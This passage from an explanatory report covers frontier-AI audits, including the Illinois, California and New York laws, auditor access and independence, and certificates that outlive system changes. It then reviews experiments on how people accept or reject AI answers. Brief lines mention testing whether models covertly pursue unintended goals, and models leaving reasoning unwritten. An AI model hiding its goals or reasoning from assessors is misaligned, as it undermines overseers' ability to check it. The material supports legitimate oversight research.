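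The comptroller's findings support a proposal by Brundage and colleagues for a body, similar to the one that oversees US financial auditors, that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Without such oversight, a city can have many audits on file and not know which are reliable.

### Outside assessments of frontier models

Outside assessment of the most advanced models has so far been mostly voluntary. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the defence think tank RUSI, describes the main assessors. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its US counterpart has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Among private organisations, METR tests models' ability to carry out substantial tasks, and Apollo Research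 tests whether models covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend.

Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the two government bodies found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release. But they rated the best practice as of January 2026 no higher than AAL-1. Assessors usually work under confidential contracts that they negotiate individually, and developers can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. Some developers don't name their assessors. Readers of a favourable assessment may therefore be unable to tell how much access the assessor had.

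Two outside assessments from 2026, by Artificial Analysis and the UK AI Security Institute, show why access matters. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, an older model answered the questions that filters flagged, so the results partly described that older model. An auditor at AAL-1 could switch such filters off and test the model alone. AAL-1 also gives the auditor the model's written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models now leave more of their reasoning unwritten, which makes this access less useful. Both assessments cover how models behave, but not whether a developer kept to its own safety rules.

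### Audit duties in law

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026, shares many duties with laws in California and New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
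|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration in 2027, safety framework and audits in 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |

The framework and audit duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and New York require these developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but do not require them to hire an auditor.

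The Illinois audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the Act, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

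Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act's third-party audits as a significant change from letting companies report on themselves. The audits will still depend heavily on what each developer has promised, because the developer writes its own safety framework. The Act lists topics the framework must cover, such as how the developer protects its unreleased models from theft. But if the commitments on a topic are modest, an auditor may truthfully report that the developer met them all.

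The Act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Such standards are well established for company accounts but new for frontier AI. Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expects many financial auditors to lack expertise in AI safety, and many AI safety researchers to lack audit experience or sufficient independence from developers.

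The European Union's AI Act requires providers to show that high-risk systems comply with it before selling them. Depending on the system, providers either do the assessment themselves or go to a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved to do it. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the Act does not address whether the assessor shares components with the system or who could have altered the evidence. The high-risk rules have been postponed, so these assessments will not be compulsory before December 2027. The EU already requires outside audits under the Digital Services Act, but those concern how online platforms handle content.

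### Access without leaks

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they show auditors. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run the model without paying for it and without its safety filters. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks of outside access, including theft of the model, accidental exposure of data, stolen login details and access that continues after the assessment ends. They rate each risk for six types of access, which range from sending a model questions to working on the computers that run it.

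The RUSI report matches these risks with technical, procedural and contractual safeguards, and assigns responsibility to the developer, the assessor or both. For example, a developer can limit continuing access by issuing logins that expire on a fixed date. Hurel and colleagues want developers and assessors to agree on common names for levels of access, adopt shared security standards, and revise both as threats change. They based the proposals on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI developers, so the severity ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates of leaks. Google supported the project.

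Illinois lets developers make auditors work on site, sign confidentiality agreements and take no notes or copies. These restrictions protect trade secrets but make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure test environments where the auditor can't remove the model and the developer can't watch the tests and prepare for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

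Cryptography may eventually let auditors check some claims without seeing the model at all. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a system that applies such proofs to AI audits. It works roughly like this:

1. The company commits to a particular model, much as it might publish a file's hash.
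2. It runs the model on an input and produces an answer.
3. Software generates a proof that the committed model gives that answer for that input.
4. The auditor checks the proof without learning the model's weights.

This would help against a company that shows auditors one system and sells another. Volkswagen did something similar with cars whose software detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested their system on models for tabular data and on a small image-recognition model, which are much simpler than the models behind current assistants. A proof also shows only that the calculation was correct, so if the approved model misreads an indemnity clause, the proof will still be valid.

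### Who pays the auditor

Most third-party auditors of algorithms work for the company they audit, so they may lose the next contract if their report is harsh. Illinois forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids developers from making payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that Ghanem and Al-Bander would grade 2 out of 3 for control.

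Brundage and colleagues consider such rules necessary but not sufficient, because an auditor may still expect favourable findings to bring more work. They call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. They also recommend public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop around for a lenient auditor.

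Frontier AI has so few developers that ordinary independence rules are hard to apply. In other fields, a client that provides 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees can threaten the firm's independence. A firm that served only frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15 percent. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the developer under audit, but would let other team members hold them if they disclose it.

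One set of rough estimates puts the cost of an audit at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. The largest developers can afford this easily, but a small company that sells a contract assistant probably can't, and its customers may have to settle for a narrower audit of a few important claims.

### Certificates that outlive the system

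An audit describes a system as it was during the audit, and AI products change often. Suppose an auditor tests the contract assistant in September and finds it meets the 98 percent standard. In October the vendor switches to a newer model, and in November it lets the assistant send email without asking first. The vendor's certificate is still genuine, but the auditor never examined the product that customers now use. New York City's law allows a similar gap by letting employers use a hiring tool for up to a year after its bias audit.

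Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers get access. If one of these changes materially, the certificate would lose its status or drop to a lower level until the auditor had reviewed the change. Auditors would check different things at different intervals:

- the company's management and safety culture once or twice a year;
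- new models and serious incidents whenever they occur;
- the behaviour of the live product continuously, with automated tests.

It is not yet clear which changes should count as material. A developer may update a model every few weeks. A full audit each time would be unaffordable, but small updates can add up to a large change. Aviation regulators and information security certifiers also require organisations to keep meeting the conditions of their certificates, but what they certify changes less often.

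Until such certificates exist, the manager can ask the vendor which version the auditor tested and what has changed since. The firm could also contractually require the vendor to announce any change of model, so the manager knows when to retest the assistant.

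## Experiments on how people use AI answers

Product tests and audits can show how often an assistant makes mistakes, but the harm also depends on whether users notice them. In experiments, researchers can count how many people accept wrong answers and how many reject correct ones.

### A chatbot with hidden errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total and registered their predictions before collecting the data. Participants answered seven puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a contract and its annex might have 44 pages together, with the contract 40 pages longer than the annex, and the task would be to find the length of the annex. The right answer is 2 pages, but many people first think of 4, which would make the contract alone 44 pages long.

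In the first experiment, 121 people solved puzzles alone and 238 could use a chatbot that appeared beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot, built on GPT-4o, give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short, confident explanation.

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 93 percent of the time if it was right and 80 percent of the time if it was wrong, a difference of only 13 percentage points.

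The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Someone who had already settled on "4 pages" before seeing the chatbot give that answer still counts as having followed it. The effect on accuracy is a better measure of influence. People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles, while those with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Both chatbot figures include puzzles on which people didn't consult it.

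Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

### Whether following the chatbot was a mistake

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. That sounds irrational, but their own figures show that access to the chatbot helped on average. If the chatbot is right a share a of the time, people with access to it solve, in percent,

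71.0a + 31.5(1 − a)

The expected score with chatbot access equals the 45.8 percent that people scored alone when the chatbot's accuracy, a, is 14.3 ÷ 39.5, or about 0.36. Access therefore helps when the chatbot is right more than about 36 percent of the time, although sampling error could move this threshold by about ten percentage points. The chatbot was right about half the time, which gives an expected score of 51 percent. Someone who copied every answer would have scored about 50 percent, which is also more than the average person working alone.

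People could have done better still, getting about 73 percent right (45.8 plus half of the remaining 54.2), by keeping every right answer they could work out alone and using the chatbot only for the rest. But they would have had to know which of their own answers were right, and these puzzles are designed to make wrong answers feel right. Checking also took effort, and nobody in the first experiment earned anything for a right answer.

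In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong AI answers they saw, compared with 20 percent in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones, so the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was about 35 percentage points instead of 8.

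| Group | Solved alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, control | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

A chatbot that was right half the time no longer helped people who got pay and feedback. They solved 63 percent of the puzzles with access to it and 64 percent without, though the second figure comes from one puzzle per person and could be off by six points or more. When the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy fell by about 19 points, even though they had a reason to care and had usually seen it fail. This is better evidence of a real mistake than anything in the first experiment. It's unclear whether the money or the feedback did more to improve their judgement, because the same people got both.

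The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Access to the chatbot, which was wrong half the time, still raised their accuracy from 33 to 39 percent. People without a time limit scored 47 percent alone and 52 percent with access.

Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them.

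### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer, which the puzzle experiments didn't measure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose questions that a small model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. The errors were therefore the model's own, but far more frequent than in ordinary use.

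In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44 percent of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 3 percent. Across the unpaid groups, the share of right answers fell from 27.5 to 9.2 percent. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence in the unpaid groups rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

In the last three experiments, half the participants also earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

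| Experiment | Paid | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment explained once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder at every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

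When money was at stake, people asked the model for help less often and got more answers right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. In the experiment with reminders, people with AI answered 16 percent of the questions correctly and 76 percent wrongly. They lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI. Showing the AI's answer automatically, as search engines do, had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

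The participants may have been delegating sensibly. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they can't have been, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing how bad it was. An unpaid participant with no idea of the turtle's colour loses nothing by writing down whatever the assistant suggests. The fall in right answers is more worrying, because it means some people gave up a right answer they would otherwise have given.

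No one has tested whether people would stop saying "I don't know" as readily with a more reliable model. If they did, it would often be an improvement, because they would give a right answer instead of none. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right.

### What makes an answer convincing

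A high error rate would matter less if people could tell good answers from bad ones by reading them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested whether they can, using 301 participants and three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o). Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had calculated for its answer (its internal confidence), which participants couldn't see.

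The models' internal confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 75 to 78 percent of the time. For participants' confidence ratings, the figure was 59 to 60 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their ordinary explanations conveyed little of it.

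Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A manager could easily trust a wrong termination date in a contract summary because the summary gives three paragraphs of reasons for it.

People responded to plain wording such as "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues picked out the cases in which this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and in those cases people's estimates tracked its accuracy better. However, the participants' own final answers didn't improve. The questions covered specialist subjects such as physics, where someone who rightly doubts an answer still needs to know the subject to correct it. The same warning should be more useful to a manager checking a termination date, who can look it up in the contract.

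A model's internal confidence is also an imperfect guide to whether its answer is right. In the studies reviewed in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), confidence signals mostly scored between 70 and 85 percent on the same measure for factual questions. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time would have to discard more than half its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5 percent.

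In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults search results on nine topics, such as gun control and adult vaccines. Adding reference links to AI-generated text made people trust it more and made them more willing to share it. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. Some of this trust is misplaced, because deployed assistants' links often don't support the sentences beside them.

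Links clearly raised trust on only three of the nine topics, including inflation and jobs lost to AI, but not on gun control or vaccines. Participants who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so some of them may have been trying to check the answers.

Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that marked passages as higher or lower confidence. The highlighting lowered trust in the whole response, even when it marked some passages as high confidence. These results are ratings of trust, so they can't show whether anyone would have acted on a false statement.

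### Right answers that people turn down

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey started a line of research on under-reliance in 2015, when they introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the human alternative. If the manager catches one wrong date and goes back to reading every contract in full, that may be an overreaction, depending on how often the assistant and the manager each make mistakes.

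Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), cited by Shaw and Nave, found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks. In Li and Aral's experiment, people trusted the same text slightly less when it carried an AI label, but the difference did not hold in one of their robustness checks.

People often under-relied on the chatbot in the puzzle experiments, although the paper emphasises surrender. For every 100 puzzles in the first experiment on which the chatbot had the right answer, people consulted it on about 54, accepting its answer on 50 and rejecting it on 4. They did not consult it on the other 46 and got about 25 of those wrong. So about 25 of the 29 errors came from not asking, and 4 came from rejecting right advice. Some of these people may have wanted to solve the puzzles themselves, which is reasonable in an experiment but would do more harm at work.

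Steyvers and colleagues observed more directly what happens when people reject a model's answer. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. The answers they rejected were less likely to be correct than the model's average answer, but the ones they chose instead were correct slightly less often.

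Overruling of this kind may help explain the findings of the best-known summary of earlier research, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare results from different tasks. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

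People working with AI tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and better than the person alone when the person was better. On a task with right and wrong answers, a pairing can score below the AI only if the person changes more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. So as models improve, human review could lower accuracy more often, unless reviewers get better at choosing which answers to overrule. But most of these experiments predate the wide use of chatbots, and many used systems that made a single prediction. The average result across experiments also hides differences between tasks, with losses in decision-making and better results in creating content.

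### How opinions of an assistant change

In a more recent experiment, people reacted too weakly to both the AI's errors and its successes, whereas algorithm aversion suggests that people react too strongly to errors. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people did three tasks with the same simulated assistant. It was right 30 percent of the time when checking grammar, 60 percent when planning trips and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and the order varied. In every round, participants either answered on their own or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

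The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. If m is the current estimate, n is the weight of earlier opinion, measured in imagined past answers, and t is the number of answers seen including the new one, the estimate should change by

(result − m) ÷ (n + t)

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a manager expects the assistant to be right 70 percent of the time and gives that opinion the weight of 10 past answers. If the first answer is wrong, the estimate should fall by 0.70 ÷ 11, or 6.4 points. Participants moved about half as far as the rule required, which would be 3.3 points here.

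The results may differ partly because Biswas and colleagues measured small changes over many rounds, while studies of aversion often measure whether people will use the algorithm at all. A small fall in someone's estimate of the algorithm's accuracy can be enough to change that decision. People also decided whether to let the AI answer largely based on how accurate they believed it was, and were less likely to let it answer if they were confident in themselves.

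Opinions also carried over between tasks. A participant who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher than someone else's began the next about 3 points higher. The researchers treat any carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since a system's performance on one task can be some evidence about its general quality. But carryover is still a risk for the manager, who may see an assistant polish 50 emails and then expect too much of it on an indemnity clause.

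Biswas and colleagues cite research by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

### Signs of over-reliance in people's behaviour

An employer can't count the AI errors that workers accept without knowing where those errors are. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of over-reliance in what people do on screen. They recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's answers contained planted errors, such as false admission prices. For the article and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of those errors that remained in the participant's final work.

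| | Higher over-reliance | Lower over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the trip | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes followed by editing |
| Starting the article or trip task | No clear pattern | Reading the instructions before turning to the chatbot |
| Ranking the equipment | Returning to the chatbot for each item | Reading its answer once, then ranking the items alone |
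| Editing the summary | Scrolling, then pasting a long passage | Changing particular words and sentences |

A small group hesitated before asking the chatbot about the equipment, then accepted what it said. They were misled despite their doubts, perhaps because they turned to the same chatbot to resolve them. The researchers had told it to defend its errors if anyone challenged it, so asking again could not help.

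These signs may partly reflect how much people used the chatbot rather than how badly they judged it. Someone who ignored it completely would get a perfect score on the article and trip tasks, because the score counts errors that remain but not useful advice the person rejected. Liu and colleagues also told participants to use the chatbot and gave them 15 minutes per task, which encourages copying. An employer who used these patterns to flag careless staff could flag people who copy quickly because the text is right.

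### When errors are rare

The error rates in these experiments are much higher than most users would tolerate. Researchers need many wrong answers to measure how people respond to them, but the balance between over-reliance and under-reliance depends on how often the AI is wrong.

If the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment had been right 95 percent of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have solved 69 percent of the puzzles, compared with 46 percent without it. Of the 31 errors in every 100 puzzles, about 28 would have come when the chatbot had the right answer, about 2 from following a wrong answer, and the rest from other mistakes. By that count, under-reliance would be a far larger problem than over-reliance.

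But people would probably behave differently. If a chatbot were nearly always right, they would learn to consult it more often, which would remove many of the 28 errors. They might also stop checking and accept almost every wrong answer that remained. None of these experiments measures how much less people would check.

How serious errors are matters as well as how many there are. A wrong answer to a film question costs at most 10 cents, while a wrong liability cap can cost more than all the time the assistant saved was worth. Paying people a few cents already made them more careful, so larger stakes might make them more careful still, but a manager who reviews summaries every day may also become less attentive than someone doing seven puzzles for a researcher. Familiarity with the work should help too. Most participants knew little about the subjects they were asked about, whereas a manager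 has read contracts before. Trials with physicians do test people on cases from their own profession.

An experiment with realistic error rates would take a lot of each participant's time. If an assistant is wrong 2 percent of the time, a participant has to review 500 answers, on average, to see ten errors. Researchers can plant more errors to save time, but participants who notice them will have good reason to become more suspicious than they would be at work.

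## Experiments on making reliance more selective

A remedy for over-reliance should make people reject more wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones. It works if it raises discrimination, which is the rate at which people accept right answers minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones.

Suppose the contract assistant gives 100 answers, of which 95 are right, and the firm tries three changes. The acceptance rates are invented.

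| Change | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Number of right answers rejected | Number of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| A general warning | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 28.5 | 2.5 |
| More persuasive wording | 98% | 78% | 20 points | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| A link to the right clause | 92% | 30% | 62 points | 7.6 | 1.5 |

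The warning prevents one over-reliance error and adds 19 under-reliance errors. That could be worthwhile if a wrong answer does enormous harm, but the manager has become more cautious without judging any better. More persuasive wording reduces under-reliance errors but adds over-reliance errors, and only the link reduces both.

### Showing the system's confidence

People can use confidence figures to decide which answers to doubt, as long as the figures are well calibrated. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve logic puzzles with advice from an AI system that displayed its confidence. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percent (95 percent confidence interval 18 to 23) when the figures were well calibrated, but by only 2 percent when they were miscalibrated, an increase that may have been due to chance.

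The miscalibrated confidence figures also made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations shown with high confidence and to reject right ones shown with low confidence. People rated the system as more useful when its confidence was high, so a vendor that wants satisfied customers has a reason to display high figures.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports a similar benefit. Seeing the system's confidence led people to follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while detailed explanations left their reliance almost unchanged.

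Language models often overstate their confidence, so users would have to correct for this, for instance by treating "90 percent sure" as 70 percent. According to *Learning to Trust* (2026), people have to track errors over many answers, work out how often the system is right at each level of stated confidence, and then change which answers they accept. This would be slow for the manager. If the assistant is right 95 percent of the time when it states 99 percent confidence, only one such answer in 20 is wrong, and the manager learns from it only by discovering the error. A model update could then make what the manager learned out of date.

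### Warnings, highlighting and hidden answers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT carry a standing reminder to check what they say. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a reminder of this kind and two alternatives on 400 people, and registered their plan in advance. Each person answered two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common. It came in four versions:

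- plain advice, with an answer and a short explanation;
- the same advice with a sentence asking the reader to verify it;
- the same advice with the words that GPT-4o had been less sure of highlighted in red or pink;
- reasoning that stopped short of the answer, so that people had to work it out.

The table covers only cases where someone's first answer differed from the advice. Advice counts as good if it would have improved that answer. For the jars, following advice means moving more than halfway towards it.

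| Version | Law test: good advice followed | Law test: bad advice followed | Difference | Jars: good advice followed | Jars: bad advice followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Warning | 71% | 44% | 27 points | 74% | 53% | 21 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points | 45% | 45% | 0 points |

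On the law test, highlighting and the hidden answer clearly reduced the share of bad advice that people followed. People also seemed to follow less good advice, though that could be chance. On the jar task, people with the hidden answer followed good and bad advice equally often. They may have decided that finishing the calculation was not worth the effort in either case. Bo and colleagues conclude that these interventions generally reduce over-reliance but also reduce useful reliance.

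Highlighting may have done little because it marks unlikely words instead of doubtful claims. A model can give "about" and "roughly" similar probabilities while giving the number that follows a high one. People who saw the highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful overall.

Only the plain warning on the law test improved the researchers' main measure of appropriate reliance, the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed. This evidence is encouraging but weak. An improvement that large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, and the researchers made 12 such comparisons, so one favourable result could easily be luck. The warning made hardly any difference on the jars. Each participant saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues caution that people who see a warning constantly may learn to ignore it.

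Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that a warning made people less likely to take on an AI system's bias. That is a benefit, but it shows that people are better at telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones only if they still accept the right ones.

### Instructions to be sceptical

A company could go further and tell its staff to judge every piece of advice for themselves. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this instruction with 131 people at Paderborn University and online. Participants either distinguished real photos from AI-generated ones or sorted geometric shapes by a rule they had to work out. They did the task alone in one session and with advice from a supposed AI system in another.

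The advice was right about 90 percent of the time at first. Its accuracy then fell in steps to 75, 60 and 45 percent before returning to 90. The researchers told one group that the system generally did well and that they should use it. They told the other group to use it too, but to remain cautious, to decide for themselves when to rely on it, and to treat their intuition as a useful guide to the system's errors.

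The sceptical instruction did not help. The researchers scored how well people told the two categories apart, using a scale on which zero means guessing. Advice raised the score by 0.85 in the sceptical group and by 0.89 in the other. The groups accepted almost the same share of the advice, 77 and 78 percent. The sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice and lost about as much from incorrect advice. Peters and Scharlau conclude that the instruction made performance worse, but the overall difference is small and the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the instruction may have had no effect.

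Participants in both groups were already somewhat selective. Together they accepted 86 percent of right advice and 45 percent of wrong advice, including advice that matched what they would have answered anyway. The instruction to look for errors gave them no new way to recognise one.

### Practice at finding faults

Practice might teach people to recognise an AI system's errors. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports a test of this at Delft University of Technology. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people who had never stayed there. An AI system that was right 80 percent of the time advised them and highlighted the words that had influenced its advice.

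Participants judged two sets of ten reviews. In between, 177 of them worked through eight practice cases, in which they decided whether the advice was right, corrected misleading highlights and then saw how they had done. The other 57 simply judged eight more reviews. These are the results for the people who practised:

| Measure | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 67% | 63% |
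| Wrong at first, switched to right advice | 38% | 30% |
| Right at first, kept their answer against wrong advice | 64% | 61% |

The last two measures together fell from 102 to 91. Choosing at random would give about 100, so the practice did not make people more selective. Only the fall in accuracy was statistically clear, and tiredness may have contributed, since sessions averaged about 51 minutes.

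The practice cases may have misled people. Half the advice in them was wrong, compared with a fifth in the real task. Participants already underestimated the system, guessing that it got about six reviews in ten right. Those who saw its failures first showed the largest drop in switching to correct advice, from 43 to 29 percent, although the differences between practice orders were not statistically significant. Training new staff on a collection of the assistant's worst mistakes could have the same effect. Practice might work better if errors were as common as in normal use, or if it taught people where errors tend to occur, such as in handwritten amendments.

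### Explanations and sources

An explanation can make an answer easier to check or merely make it sound better. If the assistant says that the notice period is 90 days because clause 14.2 requires "not less than ninety days", the manager can read clause 14.2 in a few seconds. If it says 90 days because both sides need time to plan, the manager has nothing to look up. Under the checking rule, the first explanation makes a check easier (lower c) and probably makes it more likely to catch an error (higher d). The second does neither, but may still make the manager more confident.

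*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people that separated the effects of explanations and sources. Each person answered eight questions about obscure facts, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta also answered each question, correctly half the time, with or without an explanation and with or without links to three web pages.

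| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Some differences are negative because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. Comparing the rows shows that explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which raised discrimination by 16 points.

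Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but did not open them and 20 percent for those without links. Opening a link increased the time spent on a question from 1.1 to 2.1 minutes. Participants chose whether to open links, so some of the benefit may reflect differences between the people who did and those who didn't.

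The links in this experiment were real and relevant, and the linked pages were mostly accurate. Deployed assistants often give worse links, which could increase over-reliance because bad links can raise trust as much as good ones.

Explanations can also help by exposing an error. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Readers could spot this error with simple arithmetic and no outside knowledge. People still accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 percent of those with consistent ones.

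The format with the best discrimination does not always lead to the most right answers. By Kim and colleagues' figures, if people behaved as they did in the experiment, links alone would be best for an assistant that is right less than about 57 percent of the time. Above that, links with an explanation would do better, because people would reject fewer right answers. With an assistant that is right 95 percent of the time, people would end up with the right answer about 71 percent of the time using links alone and about 77 percent using links with an explanation.

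Explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37 percent of the questions correctly on their own, 50 percent after seeing the AI's answer, and 49 percent after also seeing explanations, while their confidence rose over the three stages. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, so they would have got many more questions right by copying its answers.

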